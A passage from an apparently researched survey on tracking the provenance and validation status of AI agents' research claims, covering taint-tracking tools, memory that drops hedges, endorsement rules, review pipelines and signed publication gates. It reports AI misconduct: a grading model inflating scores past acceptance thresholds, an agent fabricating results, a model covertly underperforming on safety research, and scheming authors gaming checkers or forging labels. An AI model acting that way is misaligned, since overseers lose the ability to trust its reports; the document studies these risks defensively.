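*GIF* (2026) takes another approach and measures how far tiny changes to an input shift the probabilities of the model's next words. Xu and colleagues show that this kind of signal contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word it produced. At p = 0.99 the factor is 0.01, so the signal nearly vanishes when the model is confident. For one in five outputs in their data, the open model Qwen3-8B gave the word it produced a probability above 0.99. A model that reads C1 and answers "yes" with near certainty could therefore seem not to have used C1.

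Sightline, a tool by Xu and colleagues, examines attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its text. Attention is the only way information can move from one position to another in a standard transformer. Xu and colleagues proved in Lean that, to a first approximation, an input that gets no attention has no influence. But models give every input at least a little attention. They also attend heavily to text they don't use, and text that gets little attention can still determine an answer. Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate real use. With its threshold set to miss about 1% of the true influences, it removed between 44% and 66% of the false ones, depending on the model.

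The 1% is an average over calls that resemble the ones used to set the threshold. A laboratory whose agents wrote 1,000 reviews, each drawing on ten papers, should expect about 100 unmarked influences and wouldn't know where they were. It would also need its own labelled examples, because Xu and colleagues used calls from open-source programs. Their labels count an input as used only if the output visibly reflects it or the input determined something like a decision or selection. Someone labelling a finished review can't easily see what it left out or why.

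### NeuroTaint

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which analyzes an agent's log after the run. It looks for content that influences the agent in any of three ways: by reaching an action, possibly reworded; by changing which action the agent takes; or by being stored in memory and used in a later session. To track the third, it saves the source's label with each stored note and restores the label when the agent retrieves the note.

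When the agent does something sensitive, such as writing a report, NeuroTaint compares the text with every source that could have reached it. It tries the cheapest test first:

- a unique marker that it had added to the source appears in the text;
- the longest sequence of characters that both contain, in the same order but possibly with gaps, covers at least 15% of the shorter one;
- the two have similar meanings, with a score of at least 0.60 from a model that turns text into vectors;
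- one passage of the source has a similar meaning, even if the whole document doesn't.

If nothing matches, NeuroTaint replaces the source with a neutral placeholder, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the same action. If not, the source influenced the decision.

Cai and colleagues found no benchmark for this task, so they built TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half, the source influences the action. In the other half, the agent reads the source and takes the action, but the two are unrelated. They ran each scenario five times and used the majority result.

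| Scenarios | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real influence | 200 | 187 | 108 |
| Of these, influence only on the decision | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Of these, across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| No influence | 200 | 16 | 106 |
| Of these, source and output on the same topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |

NeuroTaint scored 0.928 on F1, which combines missed influences and false alarms, while FIDES scored 0.522. The benchmark suits NeuroTaint, since the same team designed both. FIDES is meant to block dangerous actions as they happen, and for that purpose it is acceptable to treat every path from source to action as suspect. The two performed almost equally on InjecAgent, an older benchmark of unsafe actions. Still, the cross-session result shows a weakness of FIDES for research, where an agent may use a paper months after reading it.

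In the last row, NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all 14 cases where the output shared only a topic with the source. This is a problem for literature reviews, because the papers behind a review nearly always share its topic. The placeholder test has the duplication problem too, because it replaces one source at a time.

NeuroTaint also needs complete logs, which outsiders seldom have. Of the 24 systems that Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues examined in *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), 83% released their code but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. A laboratory auditing its own agents wouldn't have this problem.

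### How a hedge disappears from memory

An agent that works for weeks can't keep every paper in its prompt, so it writes notes, compresses them and later reads the compressed version. A note that began as "the probe may detect deception in M1, according to one unreplicated experiment" can easily end up as "the probe detects deception in M1".

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested this with two commercial memory products, mem0 and LangMem. Given a casual remark that "Alice" had been promoted, both rewrote it as a plain fact about her access rights, in every phrasing tested. An agent that decided on access requests then acted on the false information. This required no attacker, and it also happened when the remark had once been true but the memory never received the correction.

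The agents responded to how confident the wording was and mostly ignored where the claim came from. On all five models, a bare statement that Alice was an administrator led the agents to wrongly approve 81% of requests, and so did a version with a forged official source. Adding "probably" cut the rate to zero on the two Claude models and to between 24% and 40% on the others. "Reportedly" had no effect on four of the five. Adding an "unverified" note beside a confident statement worked on some models but had no effect on two. A firm instruction to distrust the memory stopped the wrong approvals, but only because the agents then passed every request to a human, including those where the memory was right.

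Asking the memory software to keep the speaker's original degree of confidence cut wrong approvals from 45% to 10%. Giving the agent a second, reliable source to consult brought them to zero, without sending the requests to a human.

In a later experiment, *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) tested how well a claim's status survives compression. Each of 60 claims appeared once with its status in brackets, such as "(unconfirmed)", and once with the status in a separate labelled field. A model then had to compress eight notes into 25 or 12 words. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the status 30% of the time with the field and 14% with the brackets. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56% and 41%. Even with the field, both models often lost the status under these tight limits, though the strongest model lost nothing under looser ones.

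These experiments favour recording the doubt both in a field, because fields survive compression better, and in the sentence itself, because models act on hedged wording. It is safer to store the status where the model cannot change it, even if it rewords the note. A database can hold C1's label under the claim's identifier, and ordinary code can attach the label whenever a note about C1 comes up.

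### Veracium's rule for mixed sources

When a note combines several sources, Veracium, an open-source memory library, gives it the trust level of its least trusted source. Without this rule, an agent could summarise a stranger's email together with its user's own messages, and the summary would count as something the user had said. Spencer (2026) reports in *Ground Truth First* that Veracium's first production user ran into this problem with a real mailbox.

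Veracium also stores outsiders' assertions as claims, with the claimant's name attached. Spencer tested the underlying design on 14 planted falsehoods, with three trials each, and it never repeated one as fact. Two designs that flattened everything into plain text each failed on two of the 14. A full transcript of the original messages also passed, so keeping a record of who said what probably matters more than the format. With only 14 falsehoods, zero failures is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 19%, and none of these tests isolates the weakest-source rule. In a separate experiment, a claim flagged "unconfirmed" was still stated as fact, much as in Kwon's tests.

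### One review under each method

Suppose an agent reads the paper with C1, which nobody has tested on answers of equal length, and nine papers whose claims other teams have replicated. It writes a review with two main statements:

- R1: "The probe detects deception in M1." This comes from C1.
- R2: "Asking M1 the same question twice exposes many of its lies." This comes from two of the replicated papers.

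The review also omits a third method, which one of the replicated papers supports, because the model concluded from C1 that the probe had made that method unnecessary. Ideally, the doubt about C1 would carry over to R1 and the omission but not to R2. The table assumes that a laboratory has adapted Sightline and NeuroTaint to judge one sentence at a time.

| Method | R1 | R2 | The omission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
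| FIDES or CaMeL | Marked | Marked | Covered, since the whole review is marked |
| Sightline | Almost certainly marked | Probably clean | No sentence to mark |
| NeuroTaint | Marked | Possibly a false alarm, because of the shared topic | No sentence to mark |
| Veracium's rule | Marked | Marked | Covered, since the whole review is marked |
| Memory without labels | Clean | Clean | Clean |

The simple planner and FIDES with variables both mark the review. The only difference is that FIDES with variables lets the agent start another task with a clean conversation.

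None of the methods gets all three right, but changing how the agent works would help more than a better estimate. The agent could have a quarantined model summarise each paper in a separate call. Nine of the ten summaries would then have clean labels even under the strictest rule, because C1 couldn't cause a model that had never seen it to leave out another method. A closing section that compares all ten papers would still be labelled doubtful, as it should be, because C1 could cause that kind of omission there. This approach requires more calls, and a model that reads one paper at a time can't notice when two of them conflict.

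The laboratory should also record support separately from influence. C1 supports R1, but its only link to the rest of the review is that it was in the model's input when the model wrote that text.

### Where the security analogy fails

In FIDES, "trusted" means roughly that no outsider could have tampered with the data, not that the data is right. Costa and colleagues note that models make mistakes even when everything they read is trusted. FIDES would still label such a mistake trusted. A research label also names the author, so R2's label would include "written by model version 4.1, not yet compared with the sources", and only a check could remove that entry.

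The exception for yes-or-no answers doesn't carry over either. FIDES can safely let these answers through because one bit is too small to hold a hidden instruction, but a one-bit answer can still be false. The answer to "Does the probe detect deception in M1?" is one bit, and that bit contains the entire error in C1.

A mark also has different consequences in research than in a security system. When a security system refuses a doubtful payment, somebody can approve it by hand. In research, a false premise can lead to a true conclusion. For example, the probe may respond only to length, and M2 may still rarely deceive. Throwing out C4 because of C1 might discard something true. The mark is a reason to look for other evidence about M2, but it is not evidence that M2 deceives.

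Research is easier in one respect, because honest mistakes aren't targeted at the 1% of influences that a tool like Sightline misses, while an attacker searches for them. Permissive propagation may therefore be good enough for ordinary errors, where the combined label would mark nearly everything. It is a poor choice if the model that produced C1 might be scheming, because such a model could learn what the tool misses. The combined label is then safer, even though it also marks R2.

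## Raising a claim's status after a check

The rules so far can keep or add a doubt, but they can't remove one. Under those rules alone, C1, C3 and C4 would stay marked as unchecked however many experiments anyone ran. Information-flow control therefore allows one exception, called endorsement. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, by Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, defines it as treating information as more trustworthy than the information that influenced it. An endorsement overrides the tracking, so a mistaken endorsement of C1 also removes the doubt about C1 from every claim that rests on it.

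### Endorsement in a program

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a programming language for AI agents in which every value has a label and only one instruction, `endorse`, can raise a value's trust. In the paper's example, an agent answers a stranger's email. A quarantined model reads the email and picks a category, such as "general", for the agent to use as the subject of its reply. The mail tool accepts only trusted subjects, and the category is untrusted because it came from the email. The programmer therefore has to apply `endorse` to the category before using it as the subject, and a reviewer can find every such exception by searching the program for `endorse`.

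The language also limits when the instruction works. Consider this fragment:

```
if message_from_agent_A == "C1 is ready":
    C1 = endorse(C1)
```

Agent A's message decides whether the second line runs, which is an implicit flow. The language catches it by including the label of the *context*, meaning everything that led the program to the current line. For trust, the rule is

[result] = [context] ⊕ [target],

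where the target is the label the programmer asked for. The context here is untrusted, so C1 stays untrusted and the endorsement has no effect.

Once somebody endorses a piece of untrusted data, its label no longer shows where it came from, and the program can use it to justify further endorsements. To address this loophole, Garby and colleagues propose *robust endorsement*, which permanently marks the value as endorsed and refuses to endorse any value that already has this mark. They don't yet have a formal account of what this guarantees.

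A research claim may need several checks, so refusing a second endorsement would be too strict. It seems enough to require each check to go back to the evidence. If one reviewer approves agent A's summary of the experiment and a second reviewer reads only that summary, the second approval adds almost nothing.

Garby and colleagues also built an agent that handles banking tasks. It writes its whole plan, including any endorsements, before it reads outside data. If the user asks it to pay the bill in a certain file, the plan may endorse the account number in that file, because the user already chose to trust the file. The endorsement only records that trust. Likewise, approving C1 records that a named person accepts a particular check, and the approval adds no credibility beyond what that check provides.

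The record should name the rule applied and the exact version of the claim. *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (2011) describes a similar record for programs, in which each endorsement has its own identifier and running it logs that identifier with the endorsed value.

The record of a status change should also name the person or group that approved it, because readers may disagree about who has the authority. *Decentralized Robustness* (Chong and Myers) deals with systems whose users don't all trust each other. Each policy has an owner and counts only for users on whose behalf the owner may act. By the same logic, one laboratory's endorsement of C1 wouldn't bind another that had never accepted the first laboratory's judgement.

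### What the author shouldn't choose

Chong and Myers call a system robust if an attacker can't influence whether it releases secret information or which information it releases. For endorsement in research, this means the model that wrote a claim shouldn't choose the test, the checker or the claims to be checked.

If agent A chose the test for C1, it could pick an easy one, such as new questions from D1. If it chose the checker, it could try several and report only the most lenient one's result. If each checker wrongly passes a flawed claim one time in five, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of five checkers passes it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The log should therefore include every attempt. If agent A chose which claims to submit, it could submit C1a, which will pass, and leave out C1.

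The AI that made the claim may still propose tests, since it often has the most context on the work. Before any results come in, someone else should decide which tests count.

### The ARA Seal

The ARA Seal, the review system for Agent-Native Research Artifacts, has three levels of checking, each more expensive than the last.

| Level | What happens | What a pass lets a reader believe |
| --- | --- | --- |
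| 1. Structure | A script looks for missing files, empty fields and broken references | The record is complete enough for somebody to check |
| 2. Argument | An AI agent reads the record without running code or consulting outside sources | The cited experiments could support the claims, if they are as described |
| 3. Reproduction | A coding agent tests central claims at small scale without seeing the reported numbers | The code produces an effect in the claimed direction |

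None of the 30 artifacts that Liu and colleagues generated passed Level 1 on the first attempt, mostly because of broken references and missing fields. All passed within three rounds of automatic repair. The script also requires at least one recorded dead end, which an agent could invent, so a pass is no evidence that the agent recorded its work honestly.

At Level 2, the agent checks whether the type of evidence fits the claim. A causal claim, for example, needs an experiment that isolates the cause, and a general claim needs varied test conditions. To test the agent, Liu and colleagues planted five errors in each of 23 artifacts.

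| Planted error | Found |
| --- | --- |
| Claim citing an experiment that doesn't exist | 23 of 23 |
| Claim recommending an approach recorded as a dead end | 23 of 23 |
| Narrow result stated as a universal one | 23 of 23 |
| Missing falsification criteria | 21 of 23 |
| Experiment that claims to test a nonexistent claim | 5 of 23 |

The agent was much worse at grading. In 17 of the 23 artifacts, it rounded the average score up just enough to clear the threshold for acceptance. In 22 cases, it correctly flagged as critical a claim that contradicted the project's own record, but then gave that aspect of the work a 3 or 4 out of 5 when the scoring guide called for a 1 or 2. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model should only list problems, and that fixed rules should compute the grade from the list. The test measured only whether the agent found the planted errors, and did not measure how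 often it raised false alarms.

Level 3 starts with the claims on the artifact's list of contributions, the claims with the most dependents, and any claims the authors flag. The authors also write the list of contributions and the record of dependencies, so they can influence all three criteria. A count of dependent claims in other teams' work would be harder to manipulate.

Level 3 hides the results to prevent copying. Cecchetti and colleagues describe a sealed-bid auction with a similar problem. Alice submits a sealed bid, and Bob, who can't open it, submits "Alice's bid plus one". Both trust the auctioneer, who endorses each bid on arrival, so Bob wins by the smallest possible margin. The paper's rule of *transparent endorsement* forbids endorsing anything that might depend on information its provider isn't allowed to see. A replication needs the same protection, because a second score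 of 0.62 is evidence only if the replicator didn't get it from the original report.

Liu and colleagues count their reproduction experiment as a test of Level 3. Agents working from the artifacts of 15 papers had a success rate of 64.4%, with harder tasks weighted more heavily. The judge caught one agent fabricating results. The experiment may not have tested the isolation, since the agents' instructions omitted the expected numbers but their materials included the evidence folder. The success rate also suggests that a failed reproduction is often the agent's fault, so the label should name the agent that failed and should not mark the claim as refuted.

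If checking a claim would exceed the review's computing budget, the claim stays *unverified*, with an estimate of the computation needed. In alignment research, these will often be claims about the largest models, such as C2, which also matter most for deployment. *Unverified* therefore can't count as a partial pass, or authors would benefit from making claims that take too much computation to test.

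C1 would probably pass all three levels. Its record can be complete, it cites a plausible kind of experiment, and rerunning the code on D1 gives high scores for deceptive answers. The Level 2 agent might ask whether length explains the result, but only if it thought of that possibility.

### ARATest

A stricter kind of check turns the claim itself into a program. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) presents ARATest, which adapts property-based testing to research claims. In property-based testing, a programmer states a property that should hold for every input, such as "reversing a list twice gives the original list", and the software looks for a counterexample. For a research claim, a *declaration* specifies which quantities to compare, in which cases, and how to treat rounding. Ordinary code then checks the declaration against the stored evidence and returns *holds*, *violated*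 or *inconclusive*. A language model may write the declaration, but it never computes the verdict.

One paper claimed that its method trained a model 8.4 times faster than a competing method. The training times in the paper were 5,128.3 and 592.1, a ratio of 8.66, which no rounding turns into 8.4. ARATest marked the claim as violated and found a similar error in another paper. Both papers' authors confirmed the mistakes. A reader could easily miss such errors, because the wrong number appears only in the text and noticing it requires doing the division.

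He and colleagues tried ARATest on all 243 claims in 33 artifacts:

| Outcome | Claims |
| --- | --- |
| Holds | 32 |
| Violated | 8 |
| Inconclusive | 14 |
| No complete, faithful test | 189 |

Four of the eight violations came from the papers or their released data, and four came from the AI-compiled artifacts, including one in which the compiler had swapped two column headings. Rounding in the published figures caused half of the inconclusive results. Of the 189 claims without a test, 123 needed some other method, such as a proof.

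He and colleagues also planted 553 errors in tables from two papers. ARATest found all of them. A language model given the same evidence found 342, and one that could also use a calculator found 319. None of the three raised a false alarm on the 19 valid controls. ARATest's perfect score shows that its code does the arithmetic correctly when given a correct declaration, but not how often a model writes a correct one. With an earlier, smaller set of test types, an AI reviewer accepted only 18 of 24 declarations and withdrew five of the rest because they changed the claim.

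This is a weakness in the intended design, where the research agent writes the declaration for its own claim. He and colleagues acknowledge that an author could leave out the hard cases and that a reviewer might not notice. All the reviewers in their study were AI systems. The only people who reviewed any finding were the authors who confirmed the two errors.

ARATest can also send an agent to run the authors' code again and collect fresh results. Of six such tests on two papers, four returned *holds* and two were inconclusive. In a later trial without prior review of each experiment's design, only seven of 60 scheduled runs produced complete reports. In three of the four passing batches for one paper, the agent had reused a random seed or row order from the original evidence. These batches should be labeled reruns, since they add little or no new data.

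A pass in ARATest never raises a claim's status, because a pass covers only the cases checked. A violation in the reported evidence usually leads to a recommendation to mark the claim refuted, which the user can accept or reject.

### An audit of automatic verdicts

In *Rebuilding a Field's Open-Problem Catalog from the Literature*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) tested having a language model judge a problem's status itself. In October 2026 they ran a model over two catalogues of open problems, one of 1,053 problems in database research and one of 1,000 in AI. For each problem with relevant papers, the model read the titles and abstracts of up to eight and decided whether each paper solved the problem, refuted it, advanced it, restated it or was unrelated. It had to quote the sentence behind each verdict.

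The model seemed cautious. Out of about 3,400 verdicts, only 41 were "solves" or "refutes". Mandarapu and Kunkunuru then checked all 41 by hand.

| Verdict | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solves (7) | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Refutes (34) | 8 | 24 | 2 |
| Total (41) | 9 | 30 | 2 |

None of the 34 refutations disproved an open problem. The eight correct ones each contradicted a claim in the problem's description but left the problem itself open. Only one of the seven solutions answered the central question, and the other six each settled a special case. For example, one paper proved a privacy bound for convex losses, although the problem's title named the non-convex case.

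The model's most common mistake, made in nine of the 41 verdicts, was to treat a paper's report that particular methods fail as a refutation. An open problem is often about whether any method works, so a refutation would have to show that every possible method fails. In alignment research, the same mistake would turn "these four probes can't detect deception in M2" into "no probe can". Checking the evidence wouldn't reveal the error, because the quotation can be accurate and the paper sound. Somebody has to compare what the paper establishes with what would resolve the problem.

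A clearly written claim makes this comparison easier. For five of the eight correct refutations, the problem's description explicitly included the disputed claim. Most descriptions in the AI catalogue contained only a question, so a refutation had no definite claim to contradict.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru had already adopted the rule that software may propose a status change, with its evidence, but never apply it. After the audit, they called this rule the most important part of the design. The model proposed four changes, and the catalogues stayed as they were. The model's confidence can't replace human approval. It was higher on average for correct verdicts than for wrong ones, but 41 cases are far too few to set a reliable cutoff.

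The audit is itself limited because one of the two researchers judged the verdicts with a model's help and without reading the full papers. It also covers only the verdicts the model gave, so nobody knows how many real solutions the model missed.

With four proposals for about 2,000 problems, human approval takes little time. A laboratory whose agents produce hundreds of claims a week would have to choose which proposals a person should review. It could reduce the reviewing by letting failed checks add a doubt automatically, since an unnecessary doubt wastes only the time spent investigating it. Marking a claim *refuted* should still need a person's approval, because people may stop working on a true claim if it is marked refuted by mistake.

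### Checkers that share the author's blind spots

Using a different model as the checker helps less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

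Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models acting as judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. They also found that different models' mistakes were becoming more similar as models improved. Most of this evidence comes from benchmark questions, so the size of the effect in research review is unknown.

It could well be larger there, because an author model tends to fix the mistakes it detects. The flaws left in its paper are mostly ones it can't detect, and a similar checker may miss them too.

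Suppose 20% of an agent's claims are flawed, and a checker passes every sound claim and catches 90% of the flawed ones. The chance that a passed claim is flawed is then

0.2 × 0.1 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 2.4%.

If the checker shares some of the author's blind spots and catches only 40% of the flawed claims, the chance is

0.2 × 0.6 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 13%.

Adding a second checker with the same blind spots leaves the figure at 13%, even though the label would list two passes. A label should therefore name the model versions of both the checker and the author, so that readers can see how closely the two are related.

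Checking a claim with code or new data is likely to help more than checking it with another model. Code that divides two numbers isn't prone to the same errors as a language model, and new data can expose a flaw that every reader overlooked. But a tool only helps if the model uses it, and in the ARATest experiment, the model with the calculator used it in only 44 of 504 cases.

A laboratory could measure the overlap directly by collecting claims whose flaws the author model missed and counting how many the checker catches. The errors that Liu and colleagues planted don't measure this, because a reference to a nonexistent experiment is easy to spot once somebody looks for it, whereas the length problem in D1 looks like a good result.

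### C1 from unchecked to replicated

C1 is false in the running example. To follow a claim up to the highest status, suppose instead that the probe does detect deception. R. Osei helped write the claim, so the laboratory's head of review appoints a different checker, L. Marsh, who had no part in the work. The details are invented.

| Step | Evidence | Authority | Entry in the label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
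| 1. Record | All fields are filled in, and the link to C1a works | A script | Record complete |
| 2. Rerun | Agent B runs the code on D1 without seeing the reported scores and gets the same ones | A script that compares the scores | A pass for C1a only |
| 3. Choice of test | A written plan for 200 pairs of answers of equal length | Marsh, before anyone runs the test | Test registered, not yet run |
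| 4. Test | The probe scores the deceptive answer higher in 82% of pairs, and in 51% when the labels are shuffled | Software proposes a pass; Marsh reads a sample of the answers and approves | Passed with equal lengths |
| 5. Replication | A second team, which hasn't seen the result, gets 78% on 200 pairs with its own questions and code | The head of review, after confirming that the teams shared no data | Replicated, for version 2 and its stated conditions |

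Marsh's plan requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be above 70%. It is about 77% in the test and 72% in the replication, so both pass. The shuffled labels are a control. If the probe had still "detected" deception in 82% of pairs with shuffled labels, something would have been wrong with the test.

The entries don't include "completed" because OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research tasks without disclosing it.

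C1 has risen from 1 to 3 on the four-grade scale. The inheritance rules then raise C2 from 1 to 2, C3 from 1 to 3 and C4 from 1 to 2, although nobody has looked at those claims again. The head of review should therefore see a list of everything that depends on C1 before approving the last step.

The first three steps would go the same way for the probe from the running example. In step 4, the probe would pick the deceptive answer in only about half the pairs, so C1 would fail. If the laboratory had skipped the equal-length test, the second team might have written its own questions and still ended up with longer deceptive answers, since a convincing lie often needs extra detail. C1 would then have reached *replicated* even though it was false.

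## Blocking unvalidated claims at the point of use

C1's label makes no difference if the person writing C5 can ignore it. SLSA's *Verifying artifacts* makes the same point about software, where a record of how a program was built does nothing unless somebody inspects it. For research claims, a gate does this inspection and refuses any claim whose status is too low for the intended use. The natural place for a gate here is the software the laboratory uses to assemble M2's safety assessment, where it would reject a draft that relies on C4.

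The gate that blocks unvalidated claims has to cover every use. If authors can also paste a paragraph into the assessment by hand, the gate checks only claims from people who follow the procedure. The validation label also has to be hard to forge, or an agent could write "replicated" into its own record. And the gate has to block any claim whose status is missing or unreadable, because otherwise the easiest way to get a doubtful claim through would be to delete its label.

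### Signed software supply chains

Software companies already run gates like this. A program passes through many hands before anyone installs it, and an attacker who controls one step can change the result. In one attack, hackers redirected downloads of the Linux Mint operating system to an altered copy, although every package in it carried a signature. Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019), in *in-toto*, present a system that checks the whole chain:

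1. The project's owner signs a *layout*, which lists the required steps, their order and who may perform each one.
2. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the files that went in and the files that came out.
3. Before using the program, the customer's software compares these records with the layout. It also confirms that each step received exactly the files that an earlier step produced.

For C1, the head of review could sign a layout that requires an inspection of the test questions, a test with answers of equal length, and a replication. Each record would include a fingerprint of the files, a short code computed from their contents. If someone edited the questions between the inspection and the test, the fingerprints would differ and the gate would refuse C1. The layout can also require several people to perform the same step and agree on the result.

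A valid signature on the inspection record shows that somebody with L. Marsh's key signed it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that Marsh read the questions carefully or that C1 is true. CNCF's *in-toto security self-assessment* lists advice on how to perform each step among the things in-toto is not meant to provide.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification that grades how hard the record is to forge. The last column of the table adapts SLSA's levels to research.

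| SLSA build level | How hard the record is to forge | Counterpart for an AI agent's experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1: a record exists | Trivial | The agent writes its own log |
| 2: a hosted platform signs the record | Takes a deliberate attack, which may be easy | The laboratory's server signs the log |
| 3: the platform also isolates each build and protects the signing key | Beyond most attackers | The agent can't reach the key or affect other runs |

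An attack in May 2026 exploited the gap between the last two levels. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes how attackers published 84 malicious packages under the name of TanStack, a software project. They proposed a code change, which a misconfigured process ran with the project's permissions. Their code planted files in a cache that the release process later used. During the release, those files stole a signing credential from memory and published the packages, bypassing the release process's conditions for publishing.

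The signatures on the malicious packages were valid, and the records correctly named TanStack's repository and release process. A gate that checked only those facts would have let the packages through. Both release runs had failed, which was a warning sign, but standard tools don't check for that. An AI agent that can tamper with the machine that scores its experiments could likewise get a valid signature on a false result.

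Even perfect isolation wouldn't help with C1, because nobody tampered with its log.

SLSA's levels also don't pass from a program to whatever uses it, so a program can reach Level 3 while depending on components at Level 0. This is deliberate, because otherwise nobody could reach a level until all their suppliers had. The same reasoning supports letting the team behind C3 record its own replication before anyone has finished checking C1. But a gate that checked only C3's own grade of 3 would let C3 through, so the gate has to use the inherited status, which is 1.

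### PAC-2026 and edits after approval

Suppose a reviewer approves "the probe may detect deception", and R. Osei then changes "may detect" to "detects". The evidence, the log and the approval are all genuine, but they apply to the earlier wording. Tiltack, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable*, call this *silent epistemic promotion*, which occurs when a claim appears better supported or more fully approved than its records justify. Their proposed protocol, PAC-2026, is meant to prevent this by requiring the record for a claim, or a whole paper, to meet six obligations before anyone may publish it.

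| Obligation | What must hold | A failure for C1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | Every required link leads to authenticated evidence | The label points to a log that somebody has replaced |
| Runs | The record lists every required experiment with its outputs, or documents that it didn't take place | The equal-length test is missing from the list |
| Measurement | The record states whether a measurement took place, didn't, or can't be verified | A blank field passes for a good result |
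| Approval | An authorised person approved this exact version | The approval covers "may detect" |
| Presentation | The page that readers see has the approved wording and limitations | The page omits "short factual questions in English" |
| History | Challenges, corrections and withdrawals are added in order, without overwriting anything | A correction replaces the original entry |

Each check returns *pass*, *fail* or *cannot verify*, and only a pass counts. There is no total score, so excellent evidence can't make up for an outdated approval.

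A claim can pass the measurement check even if nobody measured anything, as long as the record properly documents this. C1 could therefore be published with "test with equal lengths: not attempted" in its label. That is reasonable for a publication rule, since readers learn what is missing, but it means that passing PAC-2026 is no reason to rely on C1.

When all six checks pass, the software can issue a permit to publish that exact version once. The times in the record must also be in order:

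evidence cutoff ≤ decision ≤ proof of the decision ≤ verification ≤ start of approval period < end of approval period

Publication must fall within the approval period. An earlier version of the protocol used the same time for the evidence cutoff and the verification, so it accepted a proof of approval dated before the person had decided. The current version rejects such a proof. If Osei changes "detects" back to "may detect", the old permit remains invalid. The restored text needs a new evaluation and permit, and possibly a new approval.

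Tiltack and colleagues looked for loopholes by writing ten small models of the rules and having software explore every state each model could reach. The software found no violations in 110,764 states. They also deliberately broke the rules in 76 ways, and each time the software found the expected violation or, in a model of what outside observers can see, the expected blind spot. This is good evidence that the modelled rules work as intended. But the result depends on the checks themselves being correct, and the models don't cover everything at full scale.

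Another test compared PAC-2026 with a publishing system that the team had built from in-toto, OPA and a database. OPA is a policy engine, which is software that decides whether a request satisfies written rules. The comparison exposed three gaps in the system built from existing tools.

| Rule | PAC-2026 correct | in-toto and OPA correct | What got through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement status must be valid | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 | Four malformed entries |
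| Proof of approval must still be valid when checked | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | A proof that expired at that exact moment |
| The required experiment must be present | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 | Two omissions and one substitution |

The substitution, in which the system accepted a properly formatted entry for the wrong experiment, matters most for research. An agent could exploit this by submitting an easy test on D1 when the plan called for answers of equal length. Checking the entry's format fixed the two omissions, but fixing the substitution required comparing the entry with a separately stored list of required experiments.

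After repairs, the system got every case right. The results identify rules that a laboratory could easily forget when building its own gate. They don't show that in-toto is worse, because Tiltack and colleagues built the rival system themselves and chose the cases after studying both.

Nobody has tested PAC-2026 in a working newsroom, journal or laboratory, and nobody knows how often claims keep an outdated approval or whether the protocol would help reviewers notice them. Several builds agreed on all 183 scored cases in an in-house test, but the team had partly aligned them beforehand. No outside group has built the protocol from its specification alone.

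The gate is also only as reliable as the checks it depends on. Tiltack and colleagues cite a separate study in which a checker already in production accepted 291 of 302 unsupported answers. PAC-2026 would still attach those mistaken approvals to the right versions.

### What agents should admit to shared memory

AI agents that work as a team often share a memory, and they may treat whatever another agent stores there as established. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, tested policies for deciding whether to admit each claim an agent proposes to the shared memory. Teams of six agents worked through invented scenarios for six rounds. Another agent, which had no other source of information, then answered a question from the memory. The researchers ran 100 scenarios on each of four language models, including Claude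 Opus 5.

When the memory held one false claim and no true claim that contradicted it, the last agent repeated the falsehood 97% to 99% of the time. When the memory also held a true claim, only 15% of answers gave the false value alone, though others gave both. A gate that supplied any known contrary evidence with each claim it admitted would therefore help. The true claim helped less when false claims outnumbered it; with three or more false claims, 42% of answers gave only a false value.

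The most effective practical policy admitted a claim only if it had fresh support from a source marked as authoritative and nothing contradicted it. Under this policy, the last agent gave false answers 6% to 9% of the time, compared with 22% to 47% under the other policies that let it answer regularly. However, the policy admitted only 13% to 48% of the true claims.

Its success also depended on accurate marks. In some scenarios, the second source for a falsehood was a verbatim or reworded copy of the first. The table shows how often the last agent gave the false answer in those scenarios.

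| Admission policy | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy marked authoritative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Admit everything | 95% | 85% | 85% |
| Let a language model judge | 63% | 67% | 73% |
| Require two sources, counting near-identical texts as one | 0% | 68% | 75% |
| Require an authoritative source | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Require two sources, with their true lineage known | 0% | 0% | 0% |

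The policy that compared texts failed when copies were reworded, and the one that relied on marks failed when a mark was false. Only the last policy refused every copy, but it used the scenarios' own record of which source had copied which, and a real gate wouldn't normally have that record. A laboratory with a dependency graph would have some of this information. If two papers both support C1 and both rest on D1, the graph shows that they are one source, even if they are worded differently.

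A gate can use lineage to avoid counting D1 twice, but not to determine whether a claim is true, because two independent teams can make the same mistake. In a further set of scenarios, two sources independently gave the same claim. The lineage policy admitted it in 95% of the scenarios where it was false and 90% of those where it was true. The policy also refused true claims that had only one original source.

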